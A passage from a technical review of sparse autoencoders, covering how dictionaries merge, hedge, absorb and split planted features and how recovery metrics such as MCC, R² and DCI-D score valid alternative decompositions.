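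The larger SAE's remaining latents largely repeat what the smaller SAE already represents, and adding one to the smaller SAE makes its reconstruction worse. Leask and colleagues therefore use each group of these latents to replace the similar ones in the smaller SAE. The swaps almost always lowered L0, which is what we would expect if the larger SAE described the same content with more specialised latents. Some of these latents resembled several in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a more recent model, gave similar results with a cosine threshold of 0.4.

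To break down the larger latents, they trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to describe each of 49,152 GPT-2 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of the active meta-latents and chose the matching latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

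This is good evidence that the latents share structure, but weaker evidence that they merge separate features. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the rest may be what distinguishes the Einstein latent from one for Max Planck, who was also a famous German scientist. A designer could also plant "Einstein" as a single feature with a direction close to those of "scientist" and "German". A meta-SAE would break it down in the same way, even though the SAE had merged nothing.

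Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise choosing the size to suit the task. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, which suggests a stable core of features.

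Their criterion for a match was a cosine of at least 0.7. An equal blend of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so "blue" in a small SAE would count as matched by "blue square" in a larger one. Such a pair is less likely to pass their comparison of activity, because in the example with nine combinations the correlation between "blue" and "blue square" is only 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7 on correlation, 60 percent of the latents persisted for one model and 66 percent for the other, which still supports a stable core, though a somewhat smaller one.

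Peng and colleagues also expect combinations to become rarer as dictionaries grow, the opposite of what Leask and colleagues report. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk from their window. In a tiny vocabulary, the single word "sidewalktree" saves space, but in a larger one, having separate words is more useful because a tree will eventually appear on its own. One of their 4,096-latent SAEs had a latent that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Their largest SAE had separate latents for these topics.

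The two groups may disagree partly because they set sparsity differently. The GPT-2 SAEs used about 35 to 44 active latents at every size, while Peng and colleagues raised the limit from 32 in their smallest SAEs to 128 in their largest. If a dictionary grows but the number of active latents doesn't, it would be natural for the extra latents to represent combinations.

### Too few latents

In a large dictionary, latents for combinations of features can reproduce the data perfectly. A dictionary with too few latents also mixes features, but for a different reason. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this *hedging*. Their simplest experiment uses an SAE with one latent and two perpendicular features, A and B, each with strength 1. A is active on 25 percent of inputs, and the researchers vary how often B accompanies it.

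| Relationship | B active when A is active | B active when A is not | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | A alone |
| B occurs only with A | 20% | 0% | A plus about a quarter as much B |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | A plus some B, or A alone if the L1 penalty is strong |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | A minus some B |

Squared error explains the quarter in the second row. Suppose the latent reads and writes along the same direction and the SAE has no biases. The best direction is then the leading eigenvector of the matrix of average products of the two coefficients:

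$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

This eigenvector lies 13.3 degrees from A, and its component along B is 0.24 times its component along A. Its cosine with A is 0.97, so A would count as recovered even at the strict threshold of 0.95 that Tang and colleagues use.

The negative component in the last row probably comes from the decoder bias, a constant that the SAE adds to every output. B averages 0.2 on inputs without A, and the bias can supply that amount. When A is active, B averages only 0.1, so the latent has to subtract the difference.

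Giving the SAE a second latent removed the mixing in both correlated cases. Chanin and colleagues therefore blame the reconstruction error in narrow SAEs and not the sparsity penalty. (When B occurs only with A, a second latent brings a different problem, absorption.)

One test for hedging in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b was to add 64 latents to a trained SAE, continue training, and measure how far the old decoder directions moved within the space that the new latents span. A copy without the extra latents received the same training for comparison. If the old latents had been carrying parts of features that now had their own latents, they should lose those parts. When a new latent for style sheets appeared in one SAE, the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets.

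The movement was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and never reached zero, even with 65,536. The measure may overstate hedging, though. Chanin and colleagues subtract the movement towards random directions, but real latents are concentrated in the directions where activations vary most. Even accidental changes in training could therefore point more towards new latents than towards random directions.

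An SAE is likely to mix some features on SynthSAEBench too, even if it minimises its loss perfectly, because the recommended SAEs are narrow and many of the planted features are correlated.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary of the right size can still mix features if too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five perpendicular features, each active on 40 percent of inputs, so that two were active on average. One feature was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an average L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but limited its average L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the correlated feature, with the same sign as the correlation.

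A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the planted features exactly. At 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5, every latent was a mixture. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the planted dictionary had 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their error at a given sparsity, which here would rank the trained SAE above the planted dictionary.

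Chanin and Garriga-Alonso work through a small case by hand. Feature A appears alone on 40 percent of inputs and together with B on another 40 percent, always at strength 1, and only one latent may be active. Separate latents for A and B lose B whenever the two appear together, for an average error of 0.4. Replacing the latent for A with a 60:40 mixture of A and B lowers the error to 0.154. We can eliminate the error on this data by using one latent along A and another along A + B, which is the "blue square" solution again.

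They also prove that the planted dictionary is not even a local optimum if the limit sometimes excludes an active feature. Tilting another active latent slightly towards the excluded feature reduces the error in proportion to the tilt, while the added error on other inputs grows only with the square of the tilt. The proof assumes perpendicular features and an SAE without biases. Because strengths are positive, it predicts only positive mixing and can't explain the negative components in the experiments, for which the decoder bias is again a likely cause.

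Correcting the limit later doesn't always remove the wrong latents. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many of them, while one whose L0 came down from 20 recovered the planted features. This may matter for published SAEs, most of which have an L0 below 100. For one layer of Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right value is 200 to 250. Their method finds the L0 at which decoder directions overlap least, which matched the true value in their toy models. In Gemma the minimum is sometimes broad, so they recommend the method mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

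### When does a merged latent lose information?

A merged latent loses no information if we can still compute the planted coefficients from the whole code. In the example with nine combinations, "blue" is active exactly when one of "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" is, so adding the three latents' activations recovers it. The diagonals in the toy model also lose no information, because rotating the axes back recovers the original strengths.

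If strengths vary but only one combined latent is active, some information is lost. A latent halfway between "blue" and "square" takes the value 0.85 for both (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), and reconstructs both as (0.6, 0.6). It keeps the total strength but loses the balance between colour and shape. With independent uniform strengths, the average squared error is 12.5 percent of the average squared length of the activations.

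Reconstruction error is therefore a useful check, as long as the designer compares it with zero. If the error is zero and each activation has only one possible planted code, the merged latents have lost no information. Comparing the SAE's error with the planted dictionary's error under the same limit on active latents can mislead. In the experiment with 50 features, the mixed SAE had the lower error, but both dictionaries had discarded part of the data.

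## Is an absorbed or split feature an error when the planted features form a hierarchy?

"Golden retriever" and "dog" form a hierarchy because the first never appears without the second, whereas colours and shapes combine freely. SAEs trained on data with such hierarchies often return a different pair of features from the planted pair, and researchers disagree about whether that is a failure.

### A parent and its child

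Suppose we plant "dog" and "golden retriever" as perpendicular directions p and c of length 1. "Dog", the parent, is active on 25 percent of inputs. "Golden retriever", the child, is active on 5 percent, always together with "dog". Each has strength 1 when active.

The alternative list is the one we used earlier, with latents for "any other dog", along p, and "golden retriever", along p + c.

| Input | Share of inputs | Planted code | Alternative code |
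|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | 75% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Dog, not a golden retriever | 20% | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Golden retriever | 5% | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Both lists rebuild every activation exactly. The alternative lowers mean L0 from 0.30 to 0.25 and mean L1 from 0.30 to 0.27. No dictionary of any size can rebuild these activations exactly with a lower mean L1, because coefficients on directions of length 1 can't add up to less than the length of the activation they produce. An SAE that perfectly optimised a weak L1 penalty would therefore not learn the planted list.

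The alternative looks flawed when compared with the planted list. Its decoder MCC is 0.85, the average of 1 for the parent and 0.71 for the child. Its first latent is active on only four-fifths of the inputs with dogs and on no other inputs, so as a dog detector it has a recall of 0.80, a precision of 1, and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.89. Researchers call this pattern *feature absorption*, because the latent for the narrow feature has absorbed the direction of the broad one.

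The alternative has a lower penalty than the planted list, but whether it also counts as an equally valid description of the data depends on the designer's assumptions. It is ruled out if the directions must be perpendicular, but not if the coefficients only have to be sparse and non-negative.

### What the lone parents determine

Both lists contain p. The data determine p because the 20 percent of inputs with a dog that isn't a golden retriever have activations that lie exactly on p. If every dog were a golden retriever, the only non-zero activation would be p + c, and any two directions with that sum would do equally well.

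If every dog belongs to one of the breeds, adding more breeds doesn't determine the direction for "dog", because we can still add any vector to "dog" and subtract it from each breed. The same shift left colours and shapes undetermined. So if a planted parent feature never occurs without one of its children, the designer can't count it as an error when a method misses the parent's direction.

The child never appears alone, so the data show its direction only in combination with the parent's. Varying the strengths can help. If the parent has strength a and the child strength b, then

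$$a\,p + b\,c = (a-b)\,p + b\,(p+c)$$

The alternative now needs a negative coefficient whenever the child is stronger than its parent, so a designer who requires non-negative coefficients can reject it. That requirement does not rule out some other lists. For example, a list with the child direction tilted slightly away from the parent still gives non-negative codes that are no less sparse.

### The absorption study

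The example comes from a toy experiment by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), who named the phenomenon in *A is for Absorption*. They planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one active on 25 percent of inputs and three on 5 percent each, all with strength 1. An SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four features when they were independent. They then made one of the rarer features appear only with the common one, still on 5 percent of inputs. The SAE learned the alternative list for that pair and still recovered the other two features perfectly.

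They also showed algebraically why sparsity favours this. A dial δ moves the SAE from no absorption (δ = 0) to full absorption (δ = 1):

- The parent latent reads along p − δc and writes along p.
- The child latent reads along c and writes along c + δp.

On a golden retriever, the parent latent takes the value 1 − δ, and the child latent supplies the missing δp. The reconstruction is exact at every setting. If the parent appears alone with probability P₁ and with the child with probability P₂, the mean L1 is

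$$P_1 + P_2\,(2-\delta)$$

which falls steadily as δ rises. The calculation lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which makes absorption look cheaper than it is. At a fixed length, the factor 2 − δ becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This also falls all the way to δ = 1, so the conclusion holds, but the total saving in our example shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03.

Shi and colleagues rightly caution that the proof compares only SAEs that differ in this one parameter, so it doesn't show that the best possible SAE absorbs. In our example, the bound on L1 does show this for exact reconstruction.

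Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers varied the parent's strength slightly, the parent latent took a value of 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs with both features at strength 1. It stopped activating once the parent's strength fell to 0.75. In another run, the parent was absent from 5 percent of the child's appearances, and the parent latent still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when the two appeared together.

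To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues used a word's first letter, a broad feature with a known answer for every word. They trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to predict the first letter from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, and compared it with the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that family of models. No SAE matched the probe. SAEs with few active latents tended to have high precision and low recall on this task, as the dog latent does.

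One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", where a latent for that specific word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction of the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. Removing only the part of it that did not lie along the probe's direction had no significant effect.

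The study counts a word as a case of absorption when the probe classifies it correctly, all the main latents for the letter are inactive, and one other latent, aligned with the probe, clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer. The *absorption rate* is the share of words that meet these conditions. Average rates for Gemma Scope SAEs reached about 0.35 and were higher for wider and sparser SAEs. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

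Chanin and colleagues point out that these rates are probably too low, because the measure misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. But the rates also depend on hand-set thresholds, and Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of false positives. The rates describe only one task.

### What an optimal dictionary must look like

Chanin and colleagues consider one pair of features with perpendicular directions. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition for any optimal dictionary, without assuming planted features. An optimal dictionary here minimizes squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, with directions of length 1, non-negative coefficients and a bias. An ideal procedure chooses the coefficients, so the limits of an SAE's encoder don't affect the result.

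Write z for the coefficients on one input and z̄ for the same coefficients after subtracting their averages. At an optimum, every latent d must satisfy

$$-\cos(\theta_d) \in \text{ConvexHull}\left\{ \frac{\bar z}{|\min \bar z|} \;:\; z_d = 0 \right\}$$

The left side lists the negated cosines between latent d's direction and every direction in the dictionary. The right side uses only inputs on which latent d is off. For each such input, we divide every centred coefficient by the absolute value of its minimum over the whole dataset. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the resulting points. Roughly, the other latents must still vary enough while latent d is off, and the amount required depends on the angles between the directions.

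For a latent that is sometimes off, the rescaled coefficient is its value divided by its mean, minus 1. It is therefore −1 whenever the latent is off. We can check the two lists:

- **Planted list.** The directions are perpendicular, so the golden retriever coefficient must cover 0 while "dog" is off. But golden retrievers are always absent then, so the only available value is −1. The list fails.
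- **Alternative list.** The cosine is 0.71, so the value to cover is −0.71. While the first latent is off, the second ranges from −1 to 19. While the second is off, the first ranges from −1 to 4. Both intervals contain −0.71, so the list passes.

A child that is on only when its parent is on leaves the single value −1, whatever the angle between their directions. The condition then holds only if the cosine of that angle is 1, which would make the directions identical. Dorrell concludes that no optimal feature is active only when another is active.

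For a small δ > 0, we can subtract δ times the child's coefficient from the parent's coefficient and add δ times the parent's direction to the child's direction. This lowers the L1 penalty and is always possible if the parent is active whenever the child is. If the child is active without the parent on even one input, we can't make this change, because the parent's coefficient would become negative there.

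Features that each appear alone at least once can therefore satisfy the condition much more easily, but they may still not be optimal, since the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Partial absorption in the run with lone children is consistent with this, because tilting the child's direction slightly towards the parent reduces L1 in proportion to the tilt, while the added error on lone children grows only with the square of the tilt.

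Dorrell tested pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs on the kind of text the SAE was trained on. The test is lenient, because one stray activation of the child without its parent can be enough to pass. Even so, the same SAE produced violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and these tended to be nested pairs. For instance, a latent for French loan words was active across French text, including everywhere that a grammatical latent was active.

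The absence of nested latents in a trained SAE is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks hierarchies, because the SAE's objective would remove nested latents even if the network had hierarchies.

### How far splitting goes

*Feature splitting* is the more complete version of absorption: latents for narrower features replace the broad latent altogether, so each breed has a latent but "dog" does not. Dorrell treats the two as the same solution because both turn nested features into mutually exclusive categories, though absorption keeps one for "any other dog".

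Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lowercase l. They don't consider this kind of splitting a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to identify and the finer division may be useful. It is harder to notice that a latent for words that start with S doesn't fire on "short".

A feature can split even where the data has no real division. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues in which the data consisted of two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, with no subtypes within either cloud. Over a wide range of penalties, a random dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two.

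Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, splitting continues until every *ray* of data (a half-line starting at the SAE's bias) has its own latent. If an input activates two latents with different directions, one latent that points at the input can replace them at a lower L1. Our example has only two rays, along p and p + c, so splitting stops at two latents. But if the parent and child vary independently in strength, almost every golden retriever lies on its own ray, and a wider dictionary can always divide them further. A stronger penalty stops splitting sooner, because another latent helps only if some input's reconstruction error vector is still longer than the penalty coefficient λ.

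A penalty on L0 can push the other way. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for the case where "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into one direction for "fruit". If k children are active together and each has a part of its own of size α, coding only the parent is cheaper than coding only the children when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

We get this formula by weighing the k − 1 latents saved against an error of α² per child. With three active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Unlike the alternative for dogs and golden retrievers, which loses nothing, the collapsed version loses the details of the individual fruits, so it isn't an equally correct description of the data.

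Tang and colleagues also prove that if one latent can respond to all the subtypes of a concept, an encoder can also move some subtype into its own latent. This shows that absorption is possible, but it doesn't show that training makes it more likely.

### Optimal dictionaries and trained ones

All these arguments describe the best dictionary for an objective, which a trained SAE may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, grouped them into 128 possible parent–child pairs, and varied how many pairs were nested. A theorem in a research agenda by Lionel Levine shows that the best dictionary for two nested features with ideal coefficients has one direction for the parent and one for the combination, as in our alternative list.

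None of 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered the full planted list, and none contained a latent that met the definition of a merged pair. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the median planted feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent was only about 0.5 to 0.7. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a faster optimiser, gave the same result.

In the first 200 SAEs, an average input activated roughly 12 to 28 times as many latents as it had planted features, depending on the settings, so these SAEs hadn't found an equally sparse alternative. They did just as badly when no features were nested. A low recovery score on a planted tree can therefore have nothing to do with absorption, and a designer has to inspect the latents to tell whether absorption is responsible.

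### Building a hierarchy into the SAE

Some researchers treat absorption as a fault of the objective, so they change the objective. *C²R* (2026), for example, attributes absorption to objectives that measure sparsity separately for each input, and adds a penalty for choosing latents inconsistently across inputs.

The *Matryoshka SAE* of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. It puts the latents in a fixed order and must reconstruct each input several times, using only the first m₁ latents, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum of the errors:

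$$\sum_{m} \big\| x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \big\|^2$$

In our example, let the SAE reconstruct from the first latent alone and then from both. With the planted list, the first reconstruction misses only the child's part of a golden retriever, for a mean squared error of 0.05. With the alternative, the first latent is silent on golden retrievers and the first reconstruction misses them completely, for an error of 0.10. The second reconstruction is exact in both cases. Unless the sparsity penalty is very strong, the planted list now has the lower loss. (It isn't quite optimal. The first latent does slightly better if it leans a few degrees towards the child, a mild form of hedging.)

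Bussmann and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on a planted tree of features in 20 dimensions. The ordinary SAE's parent latents didn't activate when a child feature was active, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the planted features with little overlap. But the researchers also steered the Matryoshka SAE towards an average L0 of 1.23, which was the planted features' own average. Absorption lowers L0, so this target discouraged absorption, and nobody knows the right L0 for a real network.

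On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three, but it explained 70 percent of the variance rather than 72. It was better at removing one labelled concept without disturbing others. This is good evidence that such SAEs are more useful for finding broad concepts that people have named. It is weaker evidence about the network's own features because, as Shi and colleagues observe, the nested loss supplies a hierarchy in advance.

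*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) makes the hierarchy explicit by assigning each latent below the top layer to a parent and setting the latent to zero whenever that parent is off. It reconstructs the input layer by layer and occasionally moves inactive children to other parents. On GPT-2 it roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, but many of its latents never activated.

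Cao and colleagues also show that nested activity alone doesn't establish a meaningful hierarchy. One of their latents responded to words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political parties counted as its child. They therefore also require both latents to align with a probe for the child's concept. This works for their examples, but it might reject the planted pair in ours, because the linear classifier that best separates golden retrievers from all other inputs points along c alone, which is perpendicular to the parent.

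### Why planted trees reward this preference

Suppose a second designer plants our alternative list instead. One feature lies along p and is active on 20 percent of inputs. The other lies along p + c, is active on 5 percent with strength 1.41, and never occurs with the first feature. This produces exactly the same activations as the first testbed, but the ranking of the two methods reverses. An SAE that absorbs now scores perfectly, and an SAE that keeps the parent active scores 0.85.

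A test with a planted tree therefore partly measures whether a method favors overlapping categories, as the test's designer does. This matters when interpreting rankings on SynthSAEBench, which puts most of its features in trees.

Success on planted trees may not carry over to language models either. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces an SAE that selects latents one at a time by matching pursuit. In synthetic tests built on the Matryoshka experiment's code, this SAE captured planted hierarchies that ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct. But in Cao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, the design did worse than a plain TopK SAE on both absorption and splitting.

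### Blind spots and re-descriptions

The case against absorption is strongest when someone wants to use a single latent as a monitor. Chanin and colleagues worry about latents for bias or deception. If a deception latent failed to activate on one kind of deception, a monitor using it would miss every case of that kind. The usual check, reading the texts that activate the latent most, wouldn't reveal the gap, because those texts would all be correct examples. In our example, the dog latent's errors are all golden retrievers, and looking only at inputs where it is active would never reveal one.

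The alternative list still contains the missing information, because adding 0.71 times the second latent's value to the first's gives the planted dog coefficient on every input. But a monitor's designer has to know which latents to add, and in a language model the broad direction may be spread over hundreds of latents for single words, each with a small share. Training a probe directly on the activations may be easier if labelled examples are available.

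Those who see absorption as a valid re-description can accept all of this. A latent that makes a poor monitor can still belong to a correct decomposition, and by Dorrell's condition the objective would produce the gap whether or not the network had a separate feature for "dog". Absorption is therefore evidence about the objective, and we need other evidence to learn how the network divides its concepts.

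There is some such evidence for first letters. The effect of the "short" latent on spelling disappeared when its component along the "starts with S" direction was removed. This suggests that the model uses that direction even for a word on which the main latent doesn't activate, so it is reasonable to call the gap an error. In our two-feature testbed, no later computation uses the activations, so the only reason to prefer "dog" and "golden retriever" over the alternative is that the designer listed them.

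## How do the standard recovery scores behave when the learned features are valid but different?

In the testbed with dogs and golden retrievers, two different lists of features produce the same activations, but computing a recovery score requires treating one list as the truth. The other list can then score perfectly or close to zero, depending on which recovery score is used.

### What each score computes

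The N planted directions are d_i, with coefficients c_i. The L learned decoder directions are w_j, and the latents have values f_j. All directions have length 1.

*Mean maximum cosine similarity* (MMCS) finds the closest latent to each planted direction and averages the cosines:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \; w_j \cdot d_i$$

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* credits the score to a 2022 report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues. Reordering the latents or adding spare ones can't lower it. But several planted features may share one latent, which matters if the dictionary is narrow. With 16,384 perpendicular features and 4,096 latents, a dictionary that contains a quarter of the planted directions exactly scores 0.25. A dictionary whose latents each blend four features equally scores 0.5, because each blend has a cosine of 0.5 with each of its four features.

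*Decoder MCC* pairs latents and features one to one, so that the sum of the absolute cosines is as large as possible, and averages over the pairs:

$$\text{decoder MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

This score equals 1 only if the matched directions agree up to order and sign. Features that a narrow dictionary leaves out don't count, so the first dictionary above scores 1 and the second 0.5, which reverses their ranking by MMCS.

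*Uniqueness* is the number of different planted features that are the closest match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. It does not depend on how close the matches are. I estimate that 4,096 latents with random directions would score about 0.88 against 16,384 random planted features.

*Activation MCC* uses the same one-to-one matching but compares coefficients:

$$\text{activation MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |\text{corr}(f_j, c_i)|$$

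The ordinary (Pearson) correlation allows reordering, rescaling and adding a constant. Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so it also allows each coefficient to pass through its own monotonic function.

*F1 of firing* treats each latent as a yes-or-no detector, so it depends on which inputs activate the latent but not on how strongly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assign to each latent the planted feature with the closest direction, compute precision and recall from the inputs on which the two are active, and average the F1 scores over the latents. This assignment can go wrong under absorption. If a parent is slightly stronger than its child, the direction of a latent that writes both is closer to the parent's. A perfect detector of golden retrievers would then be scored as a detector of dogs, and if one dog in five is a golden retriever, its F1 would be 0.33.

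*R² of a linear map* is the share of variance in the planted coefficients that the best linear formula can predict from the latents. Applying any invertible affine map to the latents, including any rotation, leaves the score unchanged. In a testbed with linearly independent planted directions, the raw activations already score 1.

*DCI disentanglement* (DCI-D) comes from a family of three scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The researcher trains a predictor for each planted coefficient, records how important each latent is to it, and converts latent j's importances into shares p_j that add up to 1. Then

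$$D_j = 1 - \frac{H(p_j)}{\log N}$$

H is the entropy, which is 0 if the latent matters for only one feature and log N if it matters equally for all N features. DCI-D is the average of D_j, weighted by each latent's total importance. A latent that matters for two features lowers the score, but several latents can matter for the same feature without lowering it.

Three alternative decompositions from earlier sections show how much the scores can disagree. In each case, a linear formula recovers every planted coefficient exactly from the learned ones. For DCI-D, importance here means the absolute weight in that formula.

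| Learned list | MMCS | Decoder MCC | Activation MCC | R² | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian features, turned by 30 degrees | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.05 |
| "Any other dog" and "golden retriever" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Nine colour-and-shape combinations | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.61 |

The right score for the first row depends on what the designer assumed. With independent Gaussian coefficients of equal variance, the turned list is equal in data, so 0.87 and 0.05 are false negatives. If the coefficients were coin tosses and the designer required independence, the same turn would be a mistake and R² would give the false result. The scores would be the same in both cases because none of the formulas uses the designer's assumptions.

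### Two quantities called MCC

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 conference papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, which also looks for causal relations between the factors. They found that 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. In that literature, MCC is a correlation between coefficients. SynthSAEBench also reports a "mean correlation coefficient", but it uses the decoder version, which does not compute a correlation.

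A result for decoder MCC may not hold for activation MCC, or the reverse. Under decoder MCC, the absorbed list in the table loses points on "golden retriever", because that latent's direction is wrong even though its activity is perfect. Under activation MCC, the list loses points on "dog" instead, because that latent has the right direction but a gap in its activity.

Neither version of MCC tests whether each latent's direction is paired with the right activity. Suppose we shuffle the decoder directions among the latents, so that the latent active on dogs now writes the direction for "sofa". The set of directions and the set of activities don't change, so both versions of MCC stay the same, but the reconstruction is ruined. F1 would fall sharply, because it matches latents to features by direction and then compares their activity.

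The shared name causes mistakes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* defines its MCC by decoder directions. It then cites what the encoder can still distinguish to explain why latents that fire too often do little to lower the score, even though the encoder isn't used to compute it.

### Tests on constructed encoders

To separate faults in the scores from faults in training, Joshi and colleagues trained no models. They drew samples of known factors, usually 1,000 samples of five factors, and computed the "learned" codes from them with a formula, such as a rescaling, a rotation or pure noise. They checked each score against four properties that a good score should have.

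**Correlation between the factors should not matter.** If the mixing stays the same, the score should too. Take two factors with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and mix them by a 30-degree rotation:

$$\hat z_1 = 0.87\, z_1 + 0.5\, z_2, \qquad \hat z_2 = -0.5\, z_1 + 0.87\, z_2$$

The correlation between a factor and a mixture that contains it is

$$\text{corr}(z_1,\; a z_1 + b z_2) = \frac{a + b\rho}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\rho}}$$

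With uncorrelated factors, both pairs have a correlation of 0.87, so activation MCC is 0.87. At ρ = 0.9, the pairs have correlations of 0.99 and 0.89, averaging 0.94. At ρ = 0.99, the average is 0.99, even though each code mixes the factors exactly as before. This happens because two highly correlated factors are nearly the same quantity, so almost any weighted sum of them correlates strongly with both. Decoder MCC doesn't have this problem and stays at 0.87 throughout if the planted directions are perpendicular.

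A rotation by exactly 45 degrees is an exception. The second code is then proportional to z₂ − z₁, which cancels the part the factors share. Activation MCC falls from 0.71 with uncorrelated factors to 0.60 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.53 at ρ = 0.99, approaching 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. Joshi and colleagues claim that activation MCC generally approaches 1 for mixed codes as the correlation becomes extreme, but this fails for mixtures that cancel the shared part. Their random mixtures rarely do this, and false positives in their experiments scored as high as 0.97.

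DCI-D had the opposite fault. It fell to nearly zero for any substantial mixing, which makes it hard to tell a lossless rotation from a useless encoder. R² didn't change with the correlation.

**Leaving out a factor should lower a score only if information is lost.** One set of encoders kept some of ten independent factors perfectly and dropped the others. Activation MCC was 1.0 even with only one factor left, because it averages over matched pairs. R² fell in proportion to the number of dropped factors, as it should. When the dropped factor was the cube of another, R² with a nonlinear predictor correctly stayed near 1. But when the dropped factor depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance, R² and DCI-D both penalized the omission even though no information was lost.

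The paper's results for DCI-D conflict. According to one proposition, the score approaches 1 no matter how many independent factors are missing, because dropped factors get no weight in the average. But in one of the experiments, the score declines steadily.

**Extra codes should not affect the score.** Some encoders divided each factor's range into intervals and gave each interval its own code, so that exactly one code per factor was active at a time. This is close to what an SAE does when it splits a feature or tiles a circle. Activation MCC was about 0.85 with two codes per factor and 0.65 with ten, although the codes together determined each factor. MCC therefore gives false negatives for a valid, finer description. DCI-D stayed near 1 for the same encoders.

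DCI-D failed on linear mixtures instead. Its score rose from 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of mixed codes per factor increased from 1.5 to 10, even though every code still combined several factors. R² can fail too. It collapsed for one encoder with nonlinear codes, and the paper's closing table marks it as failing this test, although the opening summary describes it as robust to extra codes.

**Noise should score zero.** For random codes with no information about the factors, activation MCC reached 0.83 with half as many codes as samples. The matching step causes this, because it picks the best of many accidental correlations. Joshi and colleagues estimate the largest accidental correlation among m codes and n samples as

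$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{n}}$$

They conclude that the problem depends on m/n, the ratio of codes to samples, and call activation MCC unreliable when the ratio is above 0.1. Their formula doesn't quite support this rule. At the same ratio of 0.5, it gives 0.48 for 10 codes and 20 samples but only 0.05 for 4,096 codes and 8,192 samples. The inflation is mostly a problem with very small samples, so a testbed that can generate millions of activations can avoid it.

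Their advice to report the score of a random encoder is good in any case. Even a random dictionary has a decoder MCC above zero, which depends on the number of dimensions and which more data can't lower. On SynthSAEBench, it would be about 0.15.

### How SynthSAEBench generates its activations

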